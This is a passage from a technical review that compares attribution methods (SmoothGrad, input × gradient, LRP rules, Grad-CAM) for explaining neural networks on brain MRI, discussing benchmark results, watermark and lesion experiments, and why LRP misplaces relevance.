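Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad in 2017 as a way of cleaning up gradient maps. The gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly whenever a small change in the input switches a neuron on or off, so the map for any one scan is noisy. SmoothGrad averages over many slightly different versions of the scan. Siegel and colleagues used Zennit's default settings, a noise level of 0.1 and 20 copies:

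1. Take the difference between the highest and lowest brightness in the scan and multiply it by 0.1. If brightness runs from 0 to 2,000, the result is 200.
2. Add a random number to every voxel, drawn from a normal distribution with this standard deviation.
3. Run the network on the noisy scan and compute the derivative of the output with respect to each voxel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise until there are 20 gradient maps.
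5. Average the 20 maps voxel by voxel.

In symbols, with f for the network, x for the scan and nₖ for the noise in copy k:

S = (1/20) · Σₖ ∇f(x + nₖ)

Averaging the 20 maps preserves what they have in common. If their fluctuations are independent, averaging also shrinks those fluctuations by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20.

SmoothGrad does not decompose the output into contributions from each voxel. If a network computes f = 3x₁ − x₂ from two voxels with values 2 and 1, its output is 5. The gradient is 3 for the first voxel and −1 for the second, and SmoothGrad gives the same values because noise doesn't change the gradient of a linear function. These add up to 2 rather than 5. Input × gradient gives 6 and −1, which do add up to 5. If the first voxel were 0, it would contribute nothing and input × gradient would give it 0, but SmoothGrad would still give it 3.

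*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) applies both gradient maps and input × gradient to MRI, and likewise describes the gradient as a measure of local sensitivity. SmoothGrad can therefore show where a change in the scan would alter the estimated volume of the hippocampus, but not how much of the estimate came from each place.

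In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), Böhle, Eitel and colleagues used LRP on scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. They preferred it to gradient maps, which they argued show only how susceptible the output is to changes and might miss the areas on which the network bases its decision. LRP instead divides up the output itself. They were right about gradients, but conserving the output's total does not ensure that relevance is assigned to the right regions. Results from the UK Biobank study, which shares an author (Kerstin Ritter) with the 2019 paper, suggest that the standard rule sets gave up a good deal of accuracy about location in order to divide up the output.

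The scoring favors SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values and measured only where the relevance was, so a method got no credit for the sign of its relevance values or for values that sum to the model's output. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method can show if the hippocampus or the caudate contributed more to a given diagnosis.

The masking test left open whether LRP's distant relevance could be correct because the networks used distant regions as suppressors. If they did, the output would respond to changes in those regions, so the gradient there would not be zero. SmoothGrad rarely showed distant sensitivity above the threshold, so strong reliance on a single distant structure such as the brain stem is unlikely, and most of LRP's bright spots there are probably method errors. A weak dependence spread over the whole brain could still escape notice, because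 no single voxel would stand out. Such a dependence is quite likely, since the corrected targets measure a structure relative to the rest of the brain.

SmoothGrad did worst on the thickness of the postcentral gyrus, with an FPR of 0.22. It placed the target among the top three regions in nearly everyone, so about one map in five showed the right region along with a false one. LRP's rates for this target were at least 0.63. Siegel and colleagues do not explain why SmoothGrad did worse here. The correction worked less cleanly for thickness than for most other targets, so the network may really respond to tissue elsewhere. But the correction was also less clean for the short insular gyrus, where SmoothGrad's rate was only 0.04.

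Input × gradient also did well, so the preference for SmoothGrad needs a separate argument. Siegel and colleagues point out that input × gradient measures contributions relative to an input of zero, and that a zero in a brain scan stands for background or an artefact, which is not a meaningful alternative to brain tissue. This doesn't quite fit their pipeline, in which normalisation turns a raw brightness of about 233 into zero and the empty background into −0.56. The reference is then a uniform grey block instead of an empty image, which is hardly more meaningful. It also means that a voxel with a brightness near 233 gets almost no relevance, however strongly the output depends on it.

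They object similarly to DeepLIFT, which also did well, because it needs a reference scan and they consider the average brain they used an arbitrary choice. SmoothGrad needs no reference scan, but it needs a noise level. Zennit scales the noise with the brightness range, so a few extremely bright voxels can raise the noise everywhere in the scan.

SmoothGrad also gave localised maps when *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* adapted it to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, with a separate map for each lesion. On FLAIR scans, the gradient was positive inside the lesion and negative around it, so the network responded to a bright spot on a darker background. The values fell to zero about 44 millimetres from the lesion's edge and were close to zero at other lesions. A compact map is less impressive here because outlining a lesion is a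 more local task than estimating age or diagnosing a disease.

### Other networks and other scans

Siegel and colleagues repeated the main analysis with DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They used the same training procedure, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. As before, SmoothGrad did well at every stage, and LRP and Grad-CAM did badly.

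This replication makes a fault in canonisation less likely, because DenseNet needed a different procedure, which Pahde and colleagues had developed for it, and both procedures would have had to fail in similar ways. The replication is less informative about the size of the problem, because the published comparison rescales the RMA scores for each task so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The rescaled scores show the ranking but not whether the gap between LRP and SmoothGrad grew or shrank.

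Both networks are convolutional, and Siegel and colleagues did not test transformers, which combine information from distant parts of an image more directly. They used T1-weighted and FLAIR scans but not functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, or diffusion MRI, which traces nerve fibres. Even less is known outside brain imaging, and Bhati and colleagues conclude that researchers have hardly established how well LRP works on CT, PET and other three-dimensional scans.

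Newer networks may well cause a different problem. The z+ rule assumes that hidden activations are never negative, as in a ReLU network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, where activations can be negative, Gibaru and Nyiri found that z+ typically lost 45 percent of the output during the backward pass. The loss occurred where a skip connection joins a block and both contributions are negative, because the rule passes relevance only through positive contributions. A version of the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1 kept the total but inflated the positive and negative relevance until their combined size was typically 21 times the output. Researchers in the new project at the University of Tübingen plan to compare explanation methods across several types of network, but the project's public description does not mention a comparison of LRP rules.

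## Image contrast and brightness as sources of relevance

Dropping negative contributions can explain how relevance ends up on a structure that the output does not depend on, but not why that structure is so often a ventricle or the brain stem. Siegel and colleagues suggest two further causes, both related to how these structures look on a scan. The z+ and alpha-beta rules may pull relevance toward strong edges, such as the border between tissue and fluid, and voxels with extreme values may amplify the relevance that reaches them. In either case, the map would partly reflect the scan's contrast or brightness rather than how the network uses the scan.

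### Why large values draw relevance

Suppose a neuron adds two voxels with the values 3 and 1, each with a weight of 1. LRP-0 gives the first voxel 75 percent of the relevance and the second 25 percent, although the neuron would respond equally to a change in either. It divides relevance in proportion to each voxel's value times its weight, which amounts to comparing the voxel with zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore classes LRP, along with input × gradient, as a method with an implicit baseline, meaning that the calculation uses zero as a reference value without the user choosing it.

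What zero stands for depends on how the scan was normalised. In the UK Biobank pipeline, a raw brightness x becomes

x′ = (x − 232.55) / 414.41

This step turns empty background into −0.56 and a raw brightness of about 233 into zero. If the constants were computed over the whole grid and the brain fills about a quarter of it, the average brain voxel has a raw brightness of about 930, which becomes 1.7.

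Take a first-layer neuron that computes z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b from raw scans. A neuron for normalised scans gives exactly the same result if its weights are 414.41 · wᵢ and its bias is b + 232.55 · Σᵢ wᵢ. The two networks then agree on every scan. But the contribution of voxel i has changed from wᵢxᵢ to

wᵢ · (xᵢ − 232.55)

For a background voxel, that is a change from zero to −232.55 · wᵢ. The divisor 414.41 cancels out, so scaling the brightness does not change an LRP map if the weights compensate, but shifting it does.

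In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then changed only the biases of the first layer to make a second network for the same digits with values shifted to between −1 and 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 percent and gave identical outputs. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps were also identical, but their LRP and input × gradient maps differed. They also added a checkered pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The pattern had no effect on the output, but it appeared in the LRP map of a digit.

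Both maps in such a pair can be defended, because a voxel's contribution relative to black differs from its contribution relative to grey. This defence is of little use for brain MRI, where the reference brightness of 233 has no anatomical meaning.

The same constants make the extreme-value explanation doubtful for the ventricles. Raw brightness can't be negative, so no voxel on these scans can have a normalised value below −0.56, whereas a very bright one can reach 4 or more. Ventricular fluid is nearly black on a T1-weighted scan, so its normalised values are closer to zero than those of most tissue. If relevance collects inside a ventricle, large voxel values there can't be the reason. The explanation fits the brain stem better because the brain stem contains a lot of white matter, which is bright.

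### Why edges draw relevance

Many first-layer filters respond to differences between neighbouring voxels. A filter with the weights 1 and −1, for example, outputs zero in a uniform area. Its output is 0.2 at a faint border between normalised values of 1.7 and 1.5, which might occur around the hippocampus, and 1.6 at the wall of a ventricle, where 1.7 might meet 0.1.

If a neuron in the next layer adds the two responses, the ventricle's edge gets 89 percent of the relevance and the faint border 11 percent. This split is correct if the network only adds them. If a later layer subtracts the ventricle's edge again, LRP-0 accounts for the subtraction, but z+ ignores it. This is why the ventricle's share under z+ grew with its input value in the two-input network. Contrast and dropped negative contributions may therefore be compatible explanations. Dropping the negative contributions may leave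 relevance that should have cancelled, and contrast may determine where most of it goes.

Shifting every voxel's brightness by the same amount does not change the strength of an edge, but it can change how relevance is split across it. Where brain tissue of 1.7 meets normalised background of −0.56, the filter's two contributions are 1.7 and 0.56, so z+ assigns a quarter of the relevance to empty space. On the raw scan, the background voxel would get none. Brightness and edges can therefore be tested separately by recoding the brightness values without changing the picture.

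### Indirect evidence from the UK Biobank

Siegel and colleagues report that LRP located large shapes such as the lateral ventricles disproportionately well compared with low-contrast structures deep in the brain, although it still produced artefacts. They conclude that LRP may be especially sensitive to contrast.

The evidence that image contrast is a source of relevance is weak. Siegel and colleagues' high-contrast group consists of two targets, the brain stem and a lateral ventricle, and both are also unusual in shape and size, which affects relevance mass accuracy (RMA). They left both out of their comparison of small and large structures because the targets were so extreme, so no comparison separates contrast from size.

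A method that highlighted the ventricles and the brain stem on every scan would also score well whenever one of them was the target. One could check for this by comparing how much relevance the left ventricle gets in the network that estimates its volume and in the network that estimates the brightness of the putamen. If the amounts are similar, the good score comes from the same error as the false positives.

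### The comparison with photographs

Siegel and colleagues also ran the attribution methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started with 12,419 published outlines of the labelled objects and dropped those that covered more than half the picture, since almost any map would do well on them. For the remaining 7,769, they measured how much of the relevance fell inside the outline.

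The ranking reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM, which had done badly on brain scans, scored high, and SmoothGrad fell behind. This makes a basic programming error in LRP less likely, because the same software worked on photographs. Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between the two kinds of image, but several other things changed as well:

| | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
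| Network | 3D ResNet-50, trained for the study | 2D ResNet-50 with published weights |
| Task | Mostly regression | Classification |
| Negative relevance | Converted to positive | Discarded |
| Part of the map kept | Strongest 1 percent | Strongest 5 percent |
| Ground truth | Region checked by masking and retraining | Outline of the labelled object |

The scoring discards negative values, which probably put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage and could by itself explain some of its drop. Suppose a photograph shows a black dog, and the score for "dog" rises as its fur gets darker. The gradient on the fur is then negative, so the scoring discards it even though the network relies on the fur. Input × gradient would keep the fur, because a dark pixel has a negative value after normalisation and the product of two negatives is positive. An LRP map made with z+ loses little, because it consists largely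 of positive relevance for the chosen class.

LRP also did badly on the two artificial diseases, which were classification tasks on brain scans, and this weakens the type of task as an explanation. However, the labels for these diseases came from cutoffs on continuous measurements, so evidence against the disease mattered about as much as evidence for it.

The object outlines are the largest problem. Nobody masked the objects and retrained the network, so it may have recognised some of them partly by the grass or water around them. The labelled object also tends to stand out, so a map that simply marked striking things would score well too. The reversal would be expected if LRP followed contrast, but it doesn't establish that LRP did so.

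### Watermarks in photographs of cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues tested the idea more directly with the watermark experiment. (Stefan Haufe is an author of both this paper and the UK Biobank study, so the two aren't fully independent.) The watermark, a pale logo with some text near the top of the picture, covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels. The researchers trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data. Each network had three convolutional layers.

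They scored each map by dividing the average absolute importance of the watermark pixels by the average absolute importance of all pixels in the picture. A score of 1 means that the watermark pixels were as important as the picture's average pixel, and 2 means they were twice as important. They scored every test picture with and without the watermark.

A high score has several possible explanations. If attribution methods respond to information, the score should be highest for networks that learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. If they respond to suppressors, networks trained with the balanced watermark should score well above networks that never saw one. If they respond to novelty, only the networks that never saw a watermark should score high. If the maps mainly reflect visual salience, or how much something stands out in the picture, all the networks should score high on marked pictures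 and near 1 on unmarked ones.

The results came closest to the salience pattern. The table gives the average scores for pictures of cats. The alpha-beta rule had the usual setting of alpha = 2 and beta = 1.

| Watermark during training | LRP-epsilon, marked | LRP-epsilon, unmarked | LRP-alpha-beta, marked | LRP-alpha-beta, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (mostly on dogs) | 1.97 | 1.17 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
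| Balanced | 1.76 | 1.08 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| Absent | 2.32 | 1.19 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

The researchers also applied an edge-detection filter to the pictures. Although the filter uses no information from any network, it scored 1.79 on watermarked pictures of cats, almost the same as the alpha-beta rule did for networks trained with the balanced watermark. Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture did not change the overall result.

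The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 67 percent of the variation in the scores for LRP-epsilon and 54 percent for LRP-alpha-beta. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or balanced during training explained 3 percent for both methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test images dominate the attributions, "largely independent of the actual model".

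### Recoding the colours

A watermark makes the picture brighter and adds edges, so either the brightness or the edges could have raised the relevance scores. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues reversed the coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest colour and 0 for the lightest. This preserved the information in the pictures and the strength of the edges, but the pale watermark now consisted of small numbers. New networks trained on the recoded pictures were about as accurate as the old ones.

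LRP-epsilon now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, while LRP-alpha-beta still gave it more. Apparently, LRP-epsilon had responded to the size of the input values and LRP-alpha-beta to the edges.

A single edge-detecting neuron shows why this could happen. Suppose a watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and its neighbor 0.3, with weights of 1 and −1, so the neuron's activation is 0.6. After recoding, the values are 0.1 and 0.7, and a neuron with the opposite weights has the same activation. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 between the two pixels, and the watermark pixel's share of the total absolute relevance.

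| Rule | Coding | Watermark pixel | Neighbour | Watermark's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Original | 1.5 | −0.5 | 75% |
| LRP-0 | Reversed | −0.17 | 1.17 | 13% |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | Original | 2 | −1 | 67% |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | Reversed | −1 | 2 | 33% |

Under LRP-0, a pixel with a value near zero gets almost no relevance, however sharp the edge. Alpha-beta assigns fixed totals of relevance to the positive and negative contributions, so when each side has only one pixel, the pixel values do not affect how much each receives. The watermark keeps a fair amount of the relevance simply because the neuron is active there. Clark and colleagues do not give this explanation, and real filters have more than two inputs, but it fits their findings.

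The paper reports the recoding test mainly through histograms, and its descriptions of the test differ slightly. The results section says that the alpha-beta scores rose for all three kinds of network, while the discussion mentions the shortcut networks and those trained without watermarks, but not the balanced ones.

The result is useful for brain MRI because two of the four standard rule sets use alpha-beta below the last layer. If what was found on photographs also holds for MRI, those two sets should assign more relevance to the walls of the ventricles than to tissue that is merely bright or dark. Clark and colleagues did not test z+, which the other two sets use.

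### Changing the lightness of a whole picture

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of a small area. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and coded each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the shortcut version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of the pictures in each class and lightened another quarter. In the third version, they gave every picture the same standard distribution of lightness.

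The networks learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 on the balanced ones. The researchers then compared the importance of the lightness values in the maps with the average importance of all three kinds of value.

For both versions of LRP, this share was highest in lightened pictures, lower in standard ones and lowest in darkened ones, regardless of which version of the data the network was trained on. Yet dark and light pictures were equally informative in the shortcut version of the data, and neither was informative in the balanced version. The obvious difference is that lightened pictures have larger values in the lightness channel.

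The lightness and watermark scores compare different things, so this result need not contradict the recoding test, where alpha-beta followed edges and not numbers. The lightness score compares three numbers that belong to the same pixel and feed the same neurons. When a filter receives several positive contributions, alpha-beta divides the relevance among them by size, so a larger lightness value gets more. The watermark score compares different places in the picture, where it matters more which neurons are active. A standard MRI scan has only one number per voxel, so the lightness result has no exact counterpart there, but alpha-beta divides relevance in the same way among voxels under the same filter.

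### How far the salience explanation goes

The figure of 3 percent understates how much the maps responded to training. Clark and colleagues calculated it from marked and unmarked pictures together. Unmarked pictures have no watermark to highlight, and the difference between marked and unmarked pictures accounts for most of the total variation. For marked pictures alone, a rough estimate from the published averages and standard errors is that the difference between shortcut and balanced training explains about 15 percent of the variation for LRP-epsilon and 18 percent for LRP-alpha-beta. The same method gives 3 percent for all pictures together, which matches the published figure. Even 15 to 18 percent is far too little to judge from one map whether a watermark was a shortcut.

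The salience explanation is harder to apply to the networks that had never seen a watermark. With the alpha-beta rule, the watermark received 3.18 times its share of relevance in these networks, compared with 1.77 times in the networks trained with the balanced watermark. The test images were the same, so the difference must come from the networks. The networks that had never seen a watermark were also the ones whose accuracy fell when watermarks appeared in the test images, so their maps may have correctly shown that an unfamiliar feature was affecting their output. Clark and colleagues accept that information and novelty both contribute to some extent.

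The researchers had every test picture with and without the watermark, so they could have tested faithfulness better by measuring how much adding the watermark changed each network's output and checking whether the maps tracked that change. Instead, they report only accuracy over whole test sets. A network can respond strongly to a watermark in individual pictures without losing much accuracy, and in that case high relevance on the watermark would be right.

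The experiment therefore gives good reason not to treat a bright spot as evidence of a shortcut, but weaker support for the claim that the maps hardly depend on the network. It covers only one type of network, uses default settings for every method, and does not control the information in the cats and dogs themselves. It also leaves out SmoothGrad, so it does not show whether the method that did best on brain scans would have resisted the watermark.

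### The closest test on brain scans

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, came closest to changing the brightness of brain scans and retraining. They used 990 T1-weighted scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 matched controls. They also made black-and-white versions of the scans at three brightness cutoffs, setting every voxel above the cutoff to 1 and every other voxel to 0. They trained networks on the ordinary scans and on each of the three black-and-white versions, with and without skull stripping, which made eight versions in total.

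In skull-stripped scans, removing all shades of grey made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.6 percent for the greyscale scans and between 78.1 and 81.6 percent for the black-and-white ones. Tinauer and colleagues made relevance maps using the z+ rule in every layer. The average maps for the two kinds of scan looked much alike, with relevance along the outline of the brain, and their correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. The correlation between maps for the greyscale stripped scans and unstripped scans was only 0.13, so removing the skull changed the maps far more than removing the grey tones did.

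The similarity would be expected if relevance follows edges, since the outline of a stripped brain is a strong edge in both versions. But a black-and-white scan gave the networks little information except shape, and they were about as accurate as before. They may have used the outline, as Tinauer and colleagues believe, in which case the maps were right. The similarity was also limited, since the areas with the top 10 percent of relevance had an overlap of at most 0.17, where 1 would mean that they coincided.

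Under the z+ rule, a voxel with the value zero can't receive any relevance, so on the black-and-white scans all the relevance had to fall on white voxels. The experiment can't distinguish between a method that follows edges and a network that uses shape. It also had no region known in advance to contain the information needed for the correct answer.

### What input × gradient suggests

If large voxel values caused the false positives on brain MRI, they should affect input × gradient most directly. Yet Siegel and colleagues count it among the reliable methods. This is hard to reconcile with the results on photographs, where relevance from the closely related LRP-epsilon followed the pixel values even when they were reversed.

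The two findings are compatible if the brain networks' gradient was small outside the target. Multiplying the gradient by a voxel's value can strengthen or weaken the map where the output is already sensitive, but it can't create relevance where the gradient is zero, even in a brain stem with a value of 3. SmoothGrad's results suggest that the brain networks had little sensitivity far from the target. The cat and dog networks probably responded to many parts of the picture, including the watermark, so the multiplication could amplify relevance in more places.

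Some rule sets begin with the flat rule, which ignores voxel values. Under these sets, two networks have identical maps if they differ only in which brightness counts as zero and their biases compensate for the difference. The choice of zero therefore can't account for any of the many false positives that these sets produce.

Voxel brightness alone is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Edges remain a plausible cause, but only in combination with the rules used in the middle layers. Input × gradient passes through the same strongly activated neurons at the wall of a ventricle, yet it performed well. Unlike those rules, it lets positive and negative contributions cancel at their full size.

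### An experiment that could decide

The most natural ways to recode the brightness of brain scans before retraining the networks would be uninformative. Multiplying all values by a constant has no effect, because the weights compensate. Inverting the scans and then normalising them in the usual way doesn't help either, because it only flips the sign of each voxel's value, and a network whose first-layer weights have the opposite sign has exactly the same contributions as before. Clark and colleagues got a result from inversion because their values ran from 0 to 1, so reversing them also changed which colour was coded as zero.

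A useful test of brightness would shift the zero point, as Kindermans and colleagues did. One could take the existing network for the putamen, set the zero point to the intensity of background, fluid and white matter in turn, and adjust the first-layer biases, without retraining, so that the output stayed the same. The zeros that convolutional layers add around the border of the scan would need the same shift. Any change in the relevance map would then come from the explanation method.

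Testing the effect of contrast requires retraining. One could brighten the fluid in every scan until it nearly matched the surrounding tissue, then train a new network to predict the corrected brightness of the putamen. Accuracy should hardly change, since the ventricles carry no information about this target on their own. If LRP's false relevance around the ventricles faded along with their edges, contrast would be the likely cause; otherwise, there would have to be another explanation. Altering the ventricles in some test scans would also be important, to confirm that neither network's output depends on them.

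No published MRI study appears to have run either test. Running both with z+, alpha-beta and LRP-0 in the middle layers would also show whether strong edges receive false relevance only when a rule drops or reweights negative contributions.

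## Tests with inserted lesions and radiologists' outlines

Older tests control what a network can learn by adding artificial lesions to the scans. The network has to tell images with one kind of lesion from images with another kind, or with none. Because the researchers drew the lesions, they know which pixels distinguish the images. Siegel and colleagues left the scans unaltered and changed the target instead. LRP does better with inserted lesions than in the UK Biobank test, probably because the good results come from its basic rule and because the lesions stand out from their surroundings.

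### Round spots on noise and on brain slices

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, made two classes of images, one without lesions and one with two small round lesions in each image. The lesions were 10 pixels across with soft edges, and were always in the upper half of the brain.

The background was either Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture of light and dark patches, or a slice from a real MRI scan. The researchers trimmed the noise to the outline of a brain and put the lesions in the same places on both backgrounds, so that only the background differed. Their networks had eight convolutional layers and correctly classified about 98 percent of the noise images and 94 percent of the MRI images.

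They then scored eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions. These included LRP-0 (which they call the z-rule), the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1, and deep Taylor decomposition, which amounts to the z+ rule in the hidden layers of a ReLU network.

Budding and colleagues give the scores only as bar charts. LRP-0 scored well on the MRI slices and less well on the noise, and its maps became clearer and sparser as the background became more brain-like. Plain gradient maps, which are not multiplied by image brightness, also became clearer, so the improvement probably came from the networks and not from LRP.

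The background strongly influenced the maps from deep Taylor decomposition, while the LRP-0 maps were mostly sharp. The pattern was the same on the UK Biobank scans, where input × gradient worked and the rule sets built on z+ did not. The network, as described, had no batch normalisation or skip connections, so a fault in canonisation can't explain the difference. But the comparison is based on looking at a few example maps, and Budding and colleagues do not discuss how the alpha-beta rule performed.

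They also warn that one of their three scores, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), makes results look better than they are. The AUC is the chance that a random lesion pixel has more relevance than a random pixel elsewhere. The two lesions cover about 157 of the 26,880 pixels. If 2 percent of the other pixels outrank every lesion pixel and the rest rank below them all, the AUC is 0.98 out of a possible 1, even though the 534 pixels with the highest relevance are all outside the lesions.

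More worryingly, LRP-0 marked lesion-like spots on images without lesions, mostly on the MRI slices. The gradient maps had such spots too, and the network misclassified some of the MRI images, so it may have reacted to something lesion-like at those points. Budding and colleagues could not score the maps of lesion-free images because their metrics need both lesion and background pixels. They could have measured the relevance in the lower half of the brain, where lesions never appeared, but they don't report doing so.

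### Round and irregular lesions

In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) made the task harder by putting lesions in every image. They took T1-weighted slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five pale lesions at random places in each slice. The lesions in an image were either all round or all irregular, and the network had to identify which.

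They defined the two shapes by compactness, which compares a lesion's area A with that of a circle with the same perimeter p:

compactness = 4πA / p²

A circle has a compactness of 1. Round lesions had to have a compactness above 0.8, and irregular ones below 0.4. A square, at 0.79, would just miss being classed as round, and a strip six times as long as it is wide, at 0.38, would be classed as irregular.

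Oliveira and colleagues used two versions of VGG-16, one pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell men's brain slices from women's. They then retrained between one and all five blocks of convolutional layers on the lesions. The networks were more than 90 percent accurate, except those with only one retrained block.

They scored each map by taking the n pixels with the highest absolute relevance, where n is the number of lesion pixels, and calculating the share that lay in a lesion. They did this for LRP and six other methods on the 2,371 test images that all the networks classified correctly. For comparison, they also scored two edge filters and maps of a network with random weights.

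The results for all the methods, including LRP, appear only as box plots, with no numbers in the text. Most methods found most of the lesions in the example images but seldom all of them. For every method, the scores of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even when the network was highly accurate. A good average score is therefore little help in interpreting a single patient's map.

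A map can correctly leave out a lesion if the network did not use it. Suppose an image has four lesions of equal size and the network bases its decision on the shape of two. A perfect map would put all its relevance on those two. Only half of the n top-ranked pixels would then have any relevance, so the score would be about 0.5. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *EXACT*, a platform for comparing attribution methods that includes these lesion images. They add a score that avoids it, which is the same quantity as relevance mass accuracy (RMA) and would give the perfect map in the example a 1.

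Oliveira and colleagues picked networks with nearly the same accuracy, about 89 percent after retraining all the layers. For every method, including LRP, networks pre-trained on brain slices produced better maps than those pre-trained on photographs.

This could mean that LRP describes the second kind of network less faithfully, or that those networks use more of the background. Real anatomy shows through the lesions, and a network could use the surrounding tissue to subtract it, which would make that tissue a suppressor. The score can't distinguish between the two explanations because the lesion mask records where the information is, not which pixels a particular network uses.

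### LRP maps of an untrained network

LRP gave the lesions more relevance than the rest of the brain even when the network had random weights, had learned nothing and was right half the time. This is the most important result for LRP, and the maps are in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023). The plain gradient did not highlight the lesions. LRP also favoured some other light areas, so Oliveira and colleagues suppose that the lesions stood out because their pixels were brighter.

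The choice of rule makes this explanation plausible. Oliveira and colleagues ran LRP with the default settings of the software library Captum, which use the epsilon rule with a tiny ε. In VGG-16, this is practically input × gradient. If the weights are random, the gradient has roughly the same strength everywhere, so differences in relevance between pixels come mostly from their brightness. Brightness can't be the full explanation, however, because Guided Backpropagation also highlighted the lesions, and it does not multiply by the pixel values.

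This is not necessarily an error in the method, because bright pixels may well contribute more to a random network's output, even though that output is meaningless. But it makes relevance on a lesion weak evidence that a network has learned to use lesions. An LRP score on these images is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the random network's score.

Beating the edge filters would be less impressive, because the lesions have soft borders and lie on a complicated background. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, which reuses the images but does not test LRP, reports that such filters failed on its examples for lack of clear edges.

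The two lesion studies share two authors, Kerstin Ritter and Stefan Haufe, with the UK Biobank study. These studies are useful as tests under different conditions, but they aren't an independent check.

### Artificial heads that age

The main favourable test comes from a group that includes three of the people who introduced LRP in 2015: Sebastian Lapuschkin, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek. In *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-Modal Neuroimaging*, Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2022) wanted to use LRP to explain estimates of brain age. Most earlier tests had used classifiers, so the group first checked LRP on a simulated regression task, in which they trained a network to estimate the ages of artificial heads generated with known signs of ageing.

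In the simulation, relevance had a meaningful direction even though the output was a quantity. Areas with higher relevance were evidence for a greater age, and areas with lower relevance were evidence for a lower one. Hofmann and colleagues considered this an advantage over SmoothGrad, whose maps do not show this direction. As in the earlier example of the black dog, the gradient inside a dark ventricle can be negative even though the ventricle raised the estimated age.

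This result is consistent with the high false positive rates on the UK Biobank scans, because the scoring of those scans ignored the sign of the relevance. A map can have the right sign in the places that matter and still have a good deal of relevance elsewhere.

The rules were also similar. Hofmann and colleagues combined rules by layer and set α to 1 in the alpha-beta rule, which makes it the z+ rule. That is close to EpsilonPlus and EpsilonPlusFlat, which both produced many false positives on real scans, so the simulation probably didn't succeed because of a better rule.

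The difference more likely lies in the images. Researchers who simulate heads choose what varies in them. In real brains, the ventricles, blood vessels and folds differ between people for many reasons, and some of these structures have strong edges whether or not they are related to age. The simulation could not show how LRP treats conspicuous structures in real scans when those structures hold no information about the target.

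Attribution methods in general tend to score better on images with simple backgrounds. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) tested several of them on pictures of simple objects, first against black backgrounds and then against real photographs. Scores fell with the photographic backgrounds, and every method then missed the threshold for a good result, even where the network followed a simple rule. The drop was not specific to LRP, but it is a good reason not to assume that success on artificial heads will extend to brain scans.

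The team included LRP's developers, who are unlikely to have made mistakes with the software but had more reason than most to choose a test that suited the method. The simulation is reasonable evidence about the direction of relevance, but it does not measure how often LRP marks the wrong region.

### Outlines drawn by experts

Images with real lesions are more natural than images with inserted ones, but someone, usually a radiologist, has to mark where the lesions are. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods, including LRP, with radiologists' outlines of the abnormal areas. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods did significantly worse than other radiologists who marked the same images.

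Grad-CAM did badly on the UK Biobank scans. It did better on chest X-rays, possibly because some findings there, such as an enlarged heart, take up much of the image and a coarse map is good enough. Whatever the reason, a method's rank on chest X-rays is a poor guide to its rank on brain MRI.

The larger difficulty is that an outline marks what a clinician considers abnormal, but a network may use something else. Clark and colleagues mention networks that relied on chest tubes instead of signs of disease. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube is strong evidence of the condition. A correct map of such a network would highlight the tube and score badly against an outline of the lung, while a map that wrongly highlighted the lung would score well and hide the problem the user needed to find.

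A map therefore scores well against an outline only if the clinician is right about where the information is, the network uses that information, and the map represents the network correctly. A poor score could mean that any of these three conditions failed. Outlines also can't be used to count false positives, because nobody has shown that the area outside them is uninformative.

Oliveira and colleagues decided against using expert outlines for similar reasons. Networks are supposed to find patterns that experts have missed, and such a discovery would count as an error when compared with an outline. Experts can also be wrong, for example because they learned from small studies or rely on a confounder themselves. Medical opinion changes too, and Oliveira and colleagues cite the dispute over the role of amyloid and tau deposits in dementia.

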